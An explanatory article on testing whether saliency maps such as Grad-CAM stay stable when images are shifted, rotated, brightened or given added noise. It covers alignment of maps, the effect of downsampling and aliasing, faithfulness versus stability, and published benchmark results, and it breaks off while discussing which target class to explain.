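# Measuring whether saliency maps stay stable under small image transformations, and how the scores mislead

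## Saliency maps, Grad-CAM and what it means for them to be stable

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "pneumonia". Most current classifiers are deep neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from them. A saliency map, also called an attribution map, offers a partial explanation. It is an array of numbers for how important each part of the image is to the classifier's output, and software usually draws it as a heatmap over the picture, with high numbers in red. Procedures that produce these maps are called attribution methods, and Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is among the most widely used.

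Explanation stability is the degree to which a saliency map stays the same when the image changes slightly, say by a rotation of a few degrees or a little added noise. Testing it involves changing the image, making a second map and comparing the two maps. The difficulty is knowing what the second map should look like, which depends on how the maps are computed.

### Class scores and probabilities

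A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the class score. Scores can take any value, so the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{c'} \exp S_{c'}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$ and the sum runs over all classes. Take three classes with scores 5, 3 and 1. Softmax gives the top class a probability of about 0.87. If the middle score drops from 3 to 1, that probability rises to about 0.96, although the top class's own score is unchanged. Because a probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used scores to generate images typical of a class in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. Grad-CAM also starts from the score, but the person reading the map usually sees the probability.

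### How Grad-CAM computes a map

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the image in successive layers. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. Early filters respond to edges and colours, while later ones respond to patterns closer to object parts, and the grids get coarser from layer to layer. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) chose the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail, since the fully connected layers that often follow it lose the spatial layout.

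Suppose the image is 224×224 pixels and the last convolutional layer produces 7×7 feature maps, so each cell covers a 32×32-pixel block of the image.

1. Run the image through the network. Keep the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and the score $y^c$ of the class to explain, normally the top class.
2. Compute the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map, meaning how fast the score would rise if that cell's value rose a little.
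3. Average the 49 gradients of each feature map into a single weight, $\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{i,j} \partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add the results cell by cell.
5. Replace negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU. The map so far is $\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$.
6. Stretch the 7×7 result to 224×224 by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring cells.

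If there are only two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which Grad-CAM sets to 0. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because those regions probably belong to other classes in the picture. They found that without this step, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the intended class and located objects less well.

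The finished map has 50,176 pixels but contains only 49 independent numbers. Interpolation makes it look smooth, but it cannot locate importance much more finely than one block. VGG and AlexNet, the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, gave 14×14 maps, which are still coarse. Each cell also depends on more than the 32×32 pixels beneath it, because every layer of filters widens the area that feeds into it. Both the coarse grid and this wider input area matter for stability. A coarse, smooth map can look steady while finer details of the classifier's behaviour change.

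### The other attribution methods

Grad-CAM generalises CAM, an older method that needs a network that averages its last feature maps and feeds the averages directly into the class scores. Later variants mostly change the weights. Grad-CAM++ uses only the positive gradients and weights them unequally, and LayerCAM gives each cell its own weight instead of one weight per feature map. Ablation-CAM removes parts of the network one at a time and measures how the prediction changes. Eigen-CAM uses the principal component of the feature maps, which is their main pattern of variation, and no class score.

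The plain gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues bypasses the feature maps and differentiates the class score with respect to each pixel, keeping the largest magnitude across the three colour channels. The maps have full resolution but tend to look speckled. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their maps. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient backwards through the network but discards negative values at each ReLU, producing sharp, edge-like maps.

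A gradient measures only local slope, which can be zero where an important feature has already had its full effect. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to avoid this problem. The method averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline image, usually all black, to the real image, then multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The resulting values sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images. A side effect is that black pixels always get a value of zero when the baseline is black.

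*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output score and redistributes it backward, layer by layer, to the pixels, keeping the total constant. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), needs no access to the network's internals. It divides the image into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of them, and fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs. The linear model's weights give the importance of each patch.

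### Staying the same, or moving with the image

"The same map" means different things for different transformations. If the picture gets slightly brighter, nothing in it moves, and the map should stay where it was. That property is invariance: the output does not change when the input changes. If the picture shifts to the right, the map should shift with it. That is equivariance: the output changes in the same way as the input. Writing $T$ for the transformation, $f$ for the classifier and $e$ for the attribution method,

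$$f(T(x)) = f(x) \quad\text{(invariant classifier)}, \qquad e(T(x)) = T(e(x)) \quad\text{(equivariant map)}.$$

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, derive the second requirement from the first. If the classifier gives the same output for a picture and its shifted copy, the parts that mattered in the original still matter in their new positions. They score this by averaging the agreement over many transformations.

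Their argument assumes an exactly invariant classifier. Ordinary classifiers are only roughly invariant, so a tester has to measure prediction stability, the degree to which the predicted class and its confidence stay the same, as well as explanation stability. Grad-CAM's coarse grid also limits how closely its map can follow a shift. A shift of 32 pixels moves the content by one whole cell, but a shift of 10 pixels moves it by less than a third of a cell, so even a well-behaved map will not follow it exactly.

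The vocabulary in this field is inconsistent. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found that papers use different words for the same property and also give a single word several meanings; "robustness", "sensitivity" and "consistency" often mean explanation stability. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues use "stable" differently, to mean that the prediction stays the same when one adds more features to those the explanation selected.

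### Why people want stable maps

A radiologist who scans the same patient twice, a few minutes apart, gets two nearly identical images. If the classifier reports the same finding both times but the heatmap marks the upper lung in one image and the lower lung in the other, the radiologist has no good way to tell which heatmap to trust. Subhash and colleagues raise the general concern that people assume an explanation for one input also applies to others that look similar, and make wrong decisions when it doesn't.

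In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration call consistency the first thing to check in an explanation. They applied Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM to a lesion detector on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion, and varied the X-ray dose and the rotation. The detector's accuracy stayed steady while the agreement between heatmaps fluctuated notably. This is a real warning about stability, but a limited one, because steady accuracy over the whole set does not show that each prediction stayed the same, and one of the rotations they illustrate is 50 degrees, which is not a small transformation.

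### Why stability is not correctness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map reflects what the classifier used. A map can be stable without being faithful. In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) acknowledge that a method may be perfectly stable on their benchmark and still point to irrelevant features every time. In an extreme case, a method that highlights a fixed blob in the centre of every image would produce the same map however much noise was added.

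*A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques for Visualizing Deep Learning* (Bhati, Neha and Amiruzzaman, 2024) cites work by Gao and Noble on fetal ultrasound, in which Guided Backpropagation heatmaps remained consistent although the heart varied in size, position and contrast. However, Selvaraju and colleagues showed that on a photograph of a cat and a dog, Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same heatmap for "cat" as for "dog". Some of its consistency may therefore come from highlighting visible structure in the image, and little from the classifier's reasons for choosing a particular class.

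Faithfulness is harder to test directly than stability because nobody has a true map to compare with. The usual tests alter the image and measure how the model's output changes, an idea that goes back to the occlusion experiments in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Pixel flipping alters the pixels that the map ranks highest and measures how far the class score falls. Deletion gradually blanks out pixels, from most to least important, and plots the class probability as they are removed. A faithful map should make the curve drop early, so a small area under it is good. Insertion starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

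Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out a weakness that all of these tests share, which is that the score may drop only because an image full of blanked pixels looks like nothing in the training data. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the artefacts of altering the image from faults in the classifier or the attribution method.

Faithfulness also differs from plausibility, which is how well a map agrees with what a human expert would mark. If a classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map highlights that corner, even though an expert would not. Even a faithful map gives limited information. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, stresses that saliency maps show which regions of an image a model uses but not what it detects there, and reports that they were of little use to real users in complex scenarios. Two images can produce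 identical maps over a dog's head even if the classifier used the ears in one and the texture of the fur in the other.

### Four possible outcomes

Each comparison of an image with its transformed copy gives two results, one for the prediction and one for the map. In the table, "map kept" means the map stayed the same after any needed geometric correction.

| | Map kept | Map changed |
|---|---|---|
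| **Prediction kept** | The hoped-for result, but an uninformative map produces it too | Possible fault of the attribution method, or the classifier reached the same class from different evidence |
| **Prediction changed** | Possible failure to register the change, or both classes depend on the same region | Usually expected, since the new map explains a different decision |

When a transformation changes both the prediction and the map, the attribution method may still be working correctly. The new map normally explains the new top class, and an explanation of "wolf" need not match an explanation of "husky". The change of class may well be a fault in the classifier. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar argue that comparing maps across a change of class measures the model's sensitivity rather than the explanation's fragility, and they exclude such pairs from their scores.

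Stability tests look for cases where the prediction stays the same but the map changes, and these are the hardest to trace to a cause. In one clear example, Crabbé and van der Schaar built a classifier that is invariant to the transformation and showed it a T-shirt before and after. The probability was exactly the same, yet Gradient SHAP, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over randomly drawn baselines, produced a visibly different map. Since the classifier treats the two images alike, the difference comes from the saliency method.

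Ordinary classifiers offer no such guarantee. A shift may push a dog's head out of the frame, so that the network now recognises the dog by its body, and a faithful map has to change. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image along a path so short that a person could not tell the ends apart. The network classified every image on the path correctly, yet the gradient at a single pixel swung sharply. The gradients were accurate at each point, so the swings came from the network's function itself. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that such swings are mostly meaningless, but they concede that a noisy map might accurately describe what the network does. Subhash and colleagues also trace part of the instability of explanations to the curvature of the classifier's function, but they note that the explanations from some methods change faster than the function does.

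The remaining combination, a changed prediction with an unchanged map, gets the least attention because it either earns a high stability score or is filtered out. It can be harmless. For example, two dog breeds may differ mainly in the face, and if their scores are nearly equal, a little noise can change the predicted breed while the evidence stays in the same place. But if an image has a cat on one side and a dog on the other, and the map hardly changes when the prediction switches from "cat" to "dog", the map probably has little to do with either decision.

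## Choosing the transformations and aligning the maps

To test stability, the tester first chooses which changes to make to the image and how large to make them. Each kind of change determines where the second map should lie. If the tester compares the maps in the wrong position, a correct map will look unstable.

### Intensity changes and geometric changes

Intensity changes alter pixel values without moving anything in the image. Common ones are added noise, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness, contrast, hue or saturation. The saliency map should stay where it was, so the tester can compare the maps for the original and changed images without aligning them. Noise is random, so the tester needs several noisy copies of each image.

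An intensity change can still destroy evidence. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, studied classifiers that detect damage in barley kernels, including pink fusarium, a fungal infection they define by pink markings. A large enough hue change turns the pink into another colour, and a faithful map should then change too. Heavy compression can also destroy evidence that lies in fine texture.

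Geometric changes such as shifts, rotations, scaling and flips move the content of the image, and the saliency map should move with it. A flip is the easiest to handle because every pixel lands exactly where another pixel was and nothing leaves the frame. But a flip is not a small change, and it can alter what the picture means. For example, mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side. Shifts and rotations can be as small as the tester likes, but they push some content out of the frame and leave blank areas.

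### How large a change

The tester can set the size of a transformation to match the variation expected in use. If a clinic's patients tilt by up to 5 degrees in the scanner, the tester rotates the images by up to 5 degrees. The result then applies directly to that clinic, but somebody has to measure the tilt.

The alternative is to increase the change until the classifier's performance falls by a fixed amount. Tětková and Hansen (2023), in *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, chose ranges at whose ends the probability of the correct class had fallen by about 10% on average. For ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, they arrived at these ranges:

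- rotation by up to 18 degrees either way
- scaling by a factor of 0.89 to 1.11
- shifts of up to 6% of the image size, or about 13 pixels in a 224-pixel image
- brightness changes of up to 95 on a scale of 0 to 255
- hue changes of up to 30 and saturation changes of up to 70

Changes that all look slight can disturb a classifier to very different degrees, so different transformations are not directly comparable. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) ran a ResNet50 on short clips in which a single picture changes slightly from frame to frame. The predicted class changed between frames 3% of the time when the brightness varied, 5% for shifts, 11% for scaling and 14% for one kind of noise.

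The performance rule has drawbacks. A more robust classifier is tested with stronger transformations, so scores for two classifiers may refer to different transformations. The ranges can also be larger than most people would call slight. A brightness change of 95, for example, is more than a third of the scale. The ranges may also have little to do with the images a classifier receives in use. For the barley images, Tětková and colleagues obtained ranges close to those for ordinary photographs, even though their imaging machine had already rotated and centred each kernel. In practice, that classifier would rarely receive an image rotated by 18 degrees. It is therefore useful to test up to the performance limit and mark on the resulting curve the range expected in use.

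Testing a range of transformation sizes is more informative than testing one, whichever rule sets the limit. A curve of similarity against size shows whether the map changes gradually or abruptly at the first small transformation. A single size can also happen to give an unusually high or low score. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, plotted the probability of the correct class as an object moved across the image, and found jagged curves with sudden drops between neighbouring positions. Convolutional networks also handle some shift distances much more consistently than others. For many networks, 32 pixels is one of these distances, so a test that used only 32-pixel shifts would overstate their stability.

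### The alignment procedure

For a geometric transformation $T$, the comparison takes four steps.

1. Compute a map for the original image and one for the transformed image, both for the same class, and stretch them to the size of the image.
2. Warp the original map by applying $T$ to it, or unwarp the new map by undoing $T$.
3. Apply $T$ to an all-white image, filling any blank areas with black. The pixels that stay white are present in both images, and they form the mask. When unwarping, undo $T$ on the mask as well.
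4. Compute the similarity over the masked pixels only.

Warping the original image's map and unwarping the transformed image's map are two ways to make the same comparison. Unwarping is useful with many transformed copies because it puts all their maps in the original image's coordinates. Tětková and Hansen warp the original map and compare only the parts present in both images. Some published tests skip alignment, including the benchmark by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar.

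Interpolation also introduces error. A 10-degree rotation moves pixel centres to positions between pixels, so the software blends neighbouring values. The blending hardly affects a smooth Grad-CAM map, but it blurs the speckle of a plain gradient map and lowers the similarity even if the attribution map rotates exactly with the image. The tester can estimate the loss by rotating the original map, rotating it back and comparing the result with the original.

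Masking keeps blank areas out of the comparison, but the classifier still receives them. After a rotation, the input may have black triangles in its corners, and their sharp edges can affect the prediction and the rest of the map. Tětková and Hansen padded with black and found in preliminary experiments that other fillings made a negligible difference.

Testers can shift an image without padding by cropping a larger picture at two slightly different positions. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, resize each picture to 256×256 pixels and move a 224×224 crop across it, which imitates a slight turn of the camera. Another option is a cyclic shift, in which pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other. It loses no information and makes the mathematics exact, but no camera produces such an image, and stability under cyclic shifts does not fully carry over to realistic ones.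 Shifman and Weiss tested a network whose design guarantees the same output after any cyclic shift. With realistic crops, it still changed its predicted class for about 1% of one-pixel shifts and 3% of nine-pixel shifts.

### A worked example on a 7×7 map

Suppose a 7×7 Grad-CAM map, in which each cell covers 32×32 pixels of the image, is zero except in a central 3×3 block with rows 1 2 1, 2 4 2 and 1 2 1. The image then shifts to the right. The three nonzero rows change in the same way, so we can follow just the middle one, which starts as 0 0 2 4 2 0 0.

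Cosine similarity is a simple way to compare the maps. It is the sum of their cell-by-cell products, divided by the square root of the product of the two maps' sums of squares. Maps with the same pattern score 1, and non-negative maps that do not overlap score 0.

A 32-pixel shift moves the content by exactly one cell. If the saliency map shifts with it, the map's middle row becomes 0 0 0 2 4 2 0. Without alignment, the products over the whole map add up to 24 and each map's squares add up to 36, so the similarity is 24/36, or 0.67. Alignment moves the original map by one cell too, which raises the similarity to 1, so the loss of 0.33 came entirely from comparing the maps in the wrong position.

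A 16-pixel shift puts the content halfway between cells. Warping the original map gives a middle row of 0 0 1 3 3 1 0. The map computed from the shifted image depends on how the network's last layer responds to a pattern on the border between two cells. The response may split between the cells, stay in the old cell or move to the next one.

| Shift and behaviour of the new map | Middle row of the new map | Similarity without alignment | Similarity with alignment |
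|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels, map follows | 0 0 0 2 4 2 0 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 16 pixels, response splits | 0 0 1 3 3 1 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 16 pixels, map stays | 0 0 2 4 2 0 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 16 pixels, map jumps one cell | 0 0 0 2 4 2 0 | 0.67 | 0.91 |

The unaligned comparison gives a perfect score to a map that stays in place and fails to follow the image. The aligned score still drops by 0.09 whether the map stays or jumps, so an explanation that may be as good as a 7×7 grid allows looks slightly unstable. The loss grows as the highlighted region shrinks. If only one cell is active and it stays or jumps, the aligned similarity is 0.71.

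Stretching the maps to 224×224 pixels before comparing them changes little. The unaligned 32-pixel shift then scores 0.72, and the aligned 16-pixel shift scores 0.92 if the map stays or jumps. If the response splits between two cells, the aligned shift scores 0.99, because interpolating between them flattens the peak.

Very small shifts have the opposite problem. If the image moves by one pixel and this map does not move, the aligned similarity is still above 0.999. Nearly any Grad-CAM map would pass, so a useful shift test should include distances of about half a cell and a whole cell. If the similarity is high at 32 pixels but dips at 16, the coarse grid and the network's downsampling are the likely causes of the dip.

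### Why networks do not follow shifts exactly

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so apart from effects at the border, its output shifts with its input. Downsampling breaks this property. Most convolutional networks shrink their feature maps several times by keeping only every second position, so the values they keep depend on where the content lies.

Zhang illustrates this with max pooling, which takes the largest value in each small window. Taking the maximum of each successive pair in the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 gives 0 1 0 1. After the row shifts by one position, the same operation gives 1 1 1 1, and the alternating pattern disappears. This is aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the sampling grid turns into a false, coarser one, as when wheels seem to spin backwards in films.

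The network still follows shifts that are whole multiples of its total downsampling factor. Each halving of resolution doubles that factor, so after five halvings only shifts by multiples of 32 pixels work exactly. Azulay and Weiss put the factor for another network, InceptionResNetV2, at 60, so only one in 3,600 two-dimensional shifts gives exact agreement.

This matters for Grad-CAM because it builds its maps from the last convolutional layer, after all the downsampling. Azulay and Weiss compared that layer's feature maps as an object moved. In VGG16, an older network, the response was blurred and its total strength stayed roughly the same. In two newer networks, the response was sharper and vanished at some positions. A real Grad-CAM map can therefore behave worse than any row of the worked example.

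Zhang reduces this problem by blurring each feature map slightly before downsampling it, a standard technique called anti-aliasing. In the example above, the two results become 0.5 1 0.5 1 and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75, which are much closer to each other. Blurring doesn't fully solve the problem, because the ReLU steps between layers can create new fine detail. Azulay and Weiss give a small example in which a signal and its shifted copy become 0 4 4 0 and 1 6 1 0 after blurring and sampling. Both add up to 8, but if the next step keeps only values above 5, the first becomes all zeros while the second keeps its 6.

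Later designs address the remaining problems. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced a network that adaptively chooses which positions to keep, making its output exactly invariant to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) also modifies the nonlinear layers and extends the invariance to shifts by a fraction of a pixel. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) apply similar ideas to vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and combine information across them.

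The table shows how often classifiers keep their predicted class under small shifts of images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Source | Shift | Network | Class kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azulay and Weiss | One pixel, cropped picture | VGG16 / ResNet50 / DenseNet121 | 94% / 94% / 93% |
| Azulay and Weiss | One pixel, shrunken picture on black | VGG16 / ResNet50 / DenseNet121 | 82% / 80% / 81% |
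| Zhang | Between two random crops | ResNet50, ordinary / anti-aliased | 89.2% / 91.3% |
| Zhang | Between two random crops | VGG16, ordinary / anti-aliased | 88.5% / 90.2% |
| Shifman and Weiss | One pixel, cropped picture | ResNet50 / ConvNeXt-L / DINOv2 | 94.5% / 97.9% / 97.6% |
| Shifman and Weiss | Nine pixels, cropped picture | ResNet50 / ConvNeXt-L / DINOv2 | 91.6% / 96.3% / 95.9% |
| Michaeli and Soudry | Random cyclic, whole pixels | XCiT-Small, ordinary / alias-free | 91.4% / 99.5% |
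| Michaeli and Soudry | Random cyclic, half pixels | XCiT-Small, ordinary / alias-free | 89.8% / 99.4% |

The two separate measurements of ResNet50 with one-pixel crop shifts both found that the predicted class stays the same about 94% of the time. The more recent ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 do better, but they still change class on about one image in 40 after an invisible shift. The choice of images matters at least as much as the network. Azulay and Weiss found almost no sensitivity on typical photographs, such as a centred close-up of a dog, but a class change in nearly 30% of cases for the pictures least like the training images. Testing only on clean, centred pictures will therefore overstate a network's stability.

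### Eight attribution methods under six transformations

Tětková and Hansen combined these elements in a large test. They drew 500 random ImageNet images and kept those the classifier got right, which left 391 for their main ResNet50. They applied three intensity changes (brightness, hue and saturation) and three geometric ones (rotation, scaling and shift), at evenly spaced sizes within the ranges given earlier. At each size, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the Pearson correlation between the aligned, masked maps. They also counted how many pixels were among the 1,000 most important in both maps.

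This gives one curve for the maps and one for the probability. They moved each curve up or down so that it equals 1 where the image is unchanged, and computed the area beneath it as a fraction of the largest possible area. The score is the ratio

$$S = \frac{\text{area under the map-similarity curve}}{\text{area under the probability curve}}.$$

If the areas are 0.40 and 0.95, the score is 0.42. A score below 1 means the maps were less stable than the predictions. Since the average probability falls by at most about 10% over these ranges, the denominator stays close to 1, and the score is close to the average correlation over the range.

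They tested eight attribution methods. Input × Gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, and Deconvolution is closely related to Guided Backpropagation. The three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) use different rules to pass the score back through the layers.

| Method | Brightness | Hue | Saturation | Rotation | Scaling | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
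| Input × Gradients | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 1.01 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Deconvolution | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| LRP EpsilonPlusFlat | 0.92 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| LRP EpsilonGammaBox | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

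Seven of the eight methods scored lower on every geometric change than on any intensity change. The exception was LRP EpsilonAlpha2Beta1Flat, which had its lowest score under brightness changes. Scores also differed greatly between methods. Under rotation, Guided Backpropagation scored more than six times as high as plain gradients. Some of the geometric losses may come from interpolation. Plain gradient maps are speckled, and they scored about twice as high under shifts as under rotation and scaling. Shifts need little or no blending of pixels. The experiment did not separate this effect from real instability. Tětková and Hansen report similar tendencies for VGG16 and EfficientNetV2.

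They also tested whether training on altered copies of the images, known as data augmentation, makes the maps more stable. A second ResNet50, trained with less augmentation, gave almost the same scores, so they conclude that augmentation does not reduce the problem. But the second network's training still included flips, erased patches, and random cropping with resizing, which already shifts and scales the images. The comparison shows that adding more augmentation made little difference, but it doesn't test training without any.

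Tětková and Hansen checked faithfulness with pixel flipping, blacking out up to 20% of each image. All three LRP versions were fairly stable and produced a large fall in the probability of the correct class. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution did poorly, which Tětková and Hansen attribute to the two methods depending little on the classifier, as earlier evidence had indicated. The method with the best geometric scores was therefore one of the least faithful by this measure.

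The original study did not test Grad-CAM. The follow-up on barley kernels included Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. The follow-up study again found that maps were almost as stable as predictions under intensity changes and clearly less stable under geometric ones. Neither study provides a stability score for Grad-CAM itself.

### Zoomed crops and video frames

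Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022), in *The Weighting Game*, tested Grad-CAM on photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset. They cut out a random square covering 75% to 90% of the picture, enlarged it to the original size and made a new map. They then cropped and enlarged the original map in the same way and compared the two maps with Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the ranking of the pixels' values. Because the crop lies inside the original picture, this test needs no padding or mask.

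Their other test uses artificial videos that simulate a camera zooming into a still picture and out again. It compares the maps of consecutive frames without aligning them. Each video has 150 frames, and the first half zooms in by a factor of 1.5, so if the zoom is even, the picture grows by only about 0.5% per frame. Even at the edge of a 224-pixel image, the content moves by less than a pixel between frames, so alignment would change little.

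| Method and test | ResNet50 | VGG16 | ViT-B/32 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, video frames | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.966 | 0.878 |
| Grad-CAM, zoomed crop | 0.878 | 0.782 | 0.669 | 0.593 |
| Guided Backpropagation, video frames | 0.592 | 0.599 | 0.743 | 0.444 |
| Guided Backpropagation, zoomed crop | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.132 | 0.107 |

On the video frames, Grad-CAM is about as stable for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, as for the convolutional networks, but on the zoomed crops it is much less stable for ViT-B/32 than for them. A test with only tiny changes would have missed this difference. The high video scores are also partly due to the maps' coarse grid, because a movement of less than a pixel can barely change a map whose cells are 32 pixels wide.

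Guided Backpropagation, the steadiest method under geometric changes in Tětková and Hansen's test, did much worse than Grad-CAM here. The two tests use different images, transformations and similarity measures, so their scores cannot be compared directly. For instance, the order of thousands of nearly unimportant pixels affects rank correlation much more than Pearson correlation.

### Scores for exactly invariant classifiers

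With an ordinary network, a low score may be the fault of the classifier, the attribution method or the grid. Crabbé and van der Schaar remove the first possibility by using exactly invariant classifiers. For a set $G$ of transformations, their equivariance score for an attribution method $e$ and an image $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Equiv}(e,x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{T \in G} s\big[\,e(T(x)),\; T(e(x))\,\big],$$

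where $|G|$ is the number of transformations and $s$ is cosine similarity. The formula compares each new map with the warped original map and takes the average.

They prove that gradient-based and perturbation-based methods reach a score of 1 under two conditions. First, the transformation must only rearrange pixels, as flips and cyclic shifts do. A 10-degree rotation fails this condition because it blends pixels. Second, the baseline image, which methods such as Integrated Gradients compare the picture with, must look the same after the transformation. A uniformly black image meets this condition under a cyclic shift, but a random image does not. This explains the T-shirt example from the previous section, since Gradient SHAP draws its baselines at random.

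A perfect score in this setting does not carry over to ordinary classifiers. Crabbé and van der Schaar also found that the equivariance of the maps could fall sharply in networks that were only nearly invariant. In one case, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradients lost their equivariance. They warn against assuming that invariance and equivariance decline in proportion.

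Such a drop may accurately reflect the network's behaviour, since a faithful map changes when the evidence the network uses changes. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) takes this view and criticises earlier work for treating the classifier as fixed, when it may have learned to rely on evidence that changes with the transformation.

### Constant intensity shifts and the reference point

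Intensity changes need no geometric alignment, but they can raise a similar problem with the baseline. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added the same constant image $m$ to every input and adjusted the network to cancel it. Each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant $b$. Replacing $b$ with $b - w^\top m$ gives

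$$w^\top (x + m) + (b - w^\top m) = w^\top x + b.$$

Everything after that sum is the same, so the two networks make identical predictions. Kindermans and colleagues used a small network that reads handwritten digits, and shifted the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0.

Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation each gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input gave different ones. A white pixel with a gradient of 0.3 contributes 0.3 in the first network, where its value is 1, and 0 in the second, where its value is 0. A black background pixel with the same gradient contributes 0 in the first and −0.3 in the second. The maps from layer-wise relevance propagation and from Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline also changed. SmoothGrad's maps changed whenever those of the underlying method did.

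One can reply that the two maps measure the evidence for a digit against different baselines, so they need not match. A baseline of zeros is a black image when pixel values run from 0 to 1, but a white image when they run from −1 to 0. Kindermans and colleagues' own results support this reading, since Integrated Gradients gave identical maps when the baseline was black for both networks.

They then added a checkerboard pattern instead of a uniform constant, and the black baseline failed too. The reply still works if the user also adds the checkerboard to the baseline. The difference $x - x_0$ between image and baseline is then unchanged, as are the network's outputs along the path between them, so the maps must agree. This only helps a user who knows how the data were processed. Kindermans and colleagues also point out that a bad reference is hard to notice outside images, such as in audio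 or text.

A brightness test on a fixed network is a different experiment, because nothing in the network cancels the change. The choice of reference may still affect the result. In Tětková and Hansen's table, Input × Gradients and plain gradients score almost the same on five of the six transformations. On the sixth, brightness, multiplying by the input lowers the score from 0.47 to 0.33, as one would expect if part of the added brightness passes directly into the map.

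## Checking whether the prediction stayed the same

Even correctly aligned maps can't be compared if they explain different predictions. Grad-CAM weights the feature maps differently for each class. Suppose a network's last layer has two feature maps, with weights 0.5 and −0.2 for "cat" but −0.2 and 0.5 for "dog". The feature maps have values 4 and 1 in one cell, and 0 and 3 in another. The "cat" map gives the two cells 1.8 and 0, as in the earlier example, while the "dog" map gives them 0 and 1.5. The maps don't overlap at all, although the image and the network are the same. If a little noise changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", a script that always explains the top class will record this as complete instability.

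A small change to an image can change the top class when two classes have nearly equal probabilities. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) includes a photograph for which a vision transformer gives "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 and "chocolate sauce" 0.44. The paper's method looks for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for a class, and it selects visibly different regions for these two. A brightness change that moved just 0.02 of probability from ice cream to chocolate sauce would therefore change the top class, though the evidence for each might be almost the same as before.

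### Which maps to compare

The tester can keep the target class fixed, so that both maps explain the original class even if the classifier's prediction changes. attribench, a software library for testing attribution methods, does this when it measures how much a map changes under noise. Fixing the class keeps every image in the test, but the score no longer reflects changes in the prediction. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.05 and the "cat" map doesn't change, the test counts the map as stable, even though the person using the classifier sees the word "dog" and a map for "dog".

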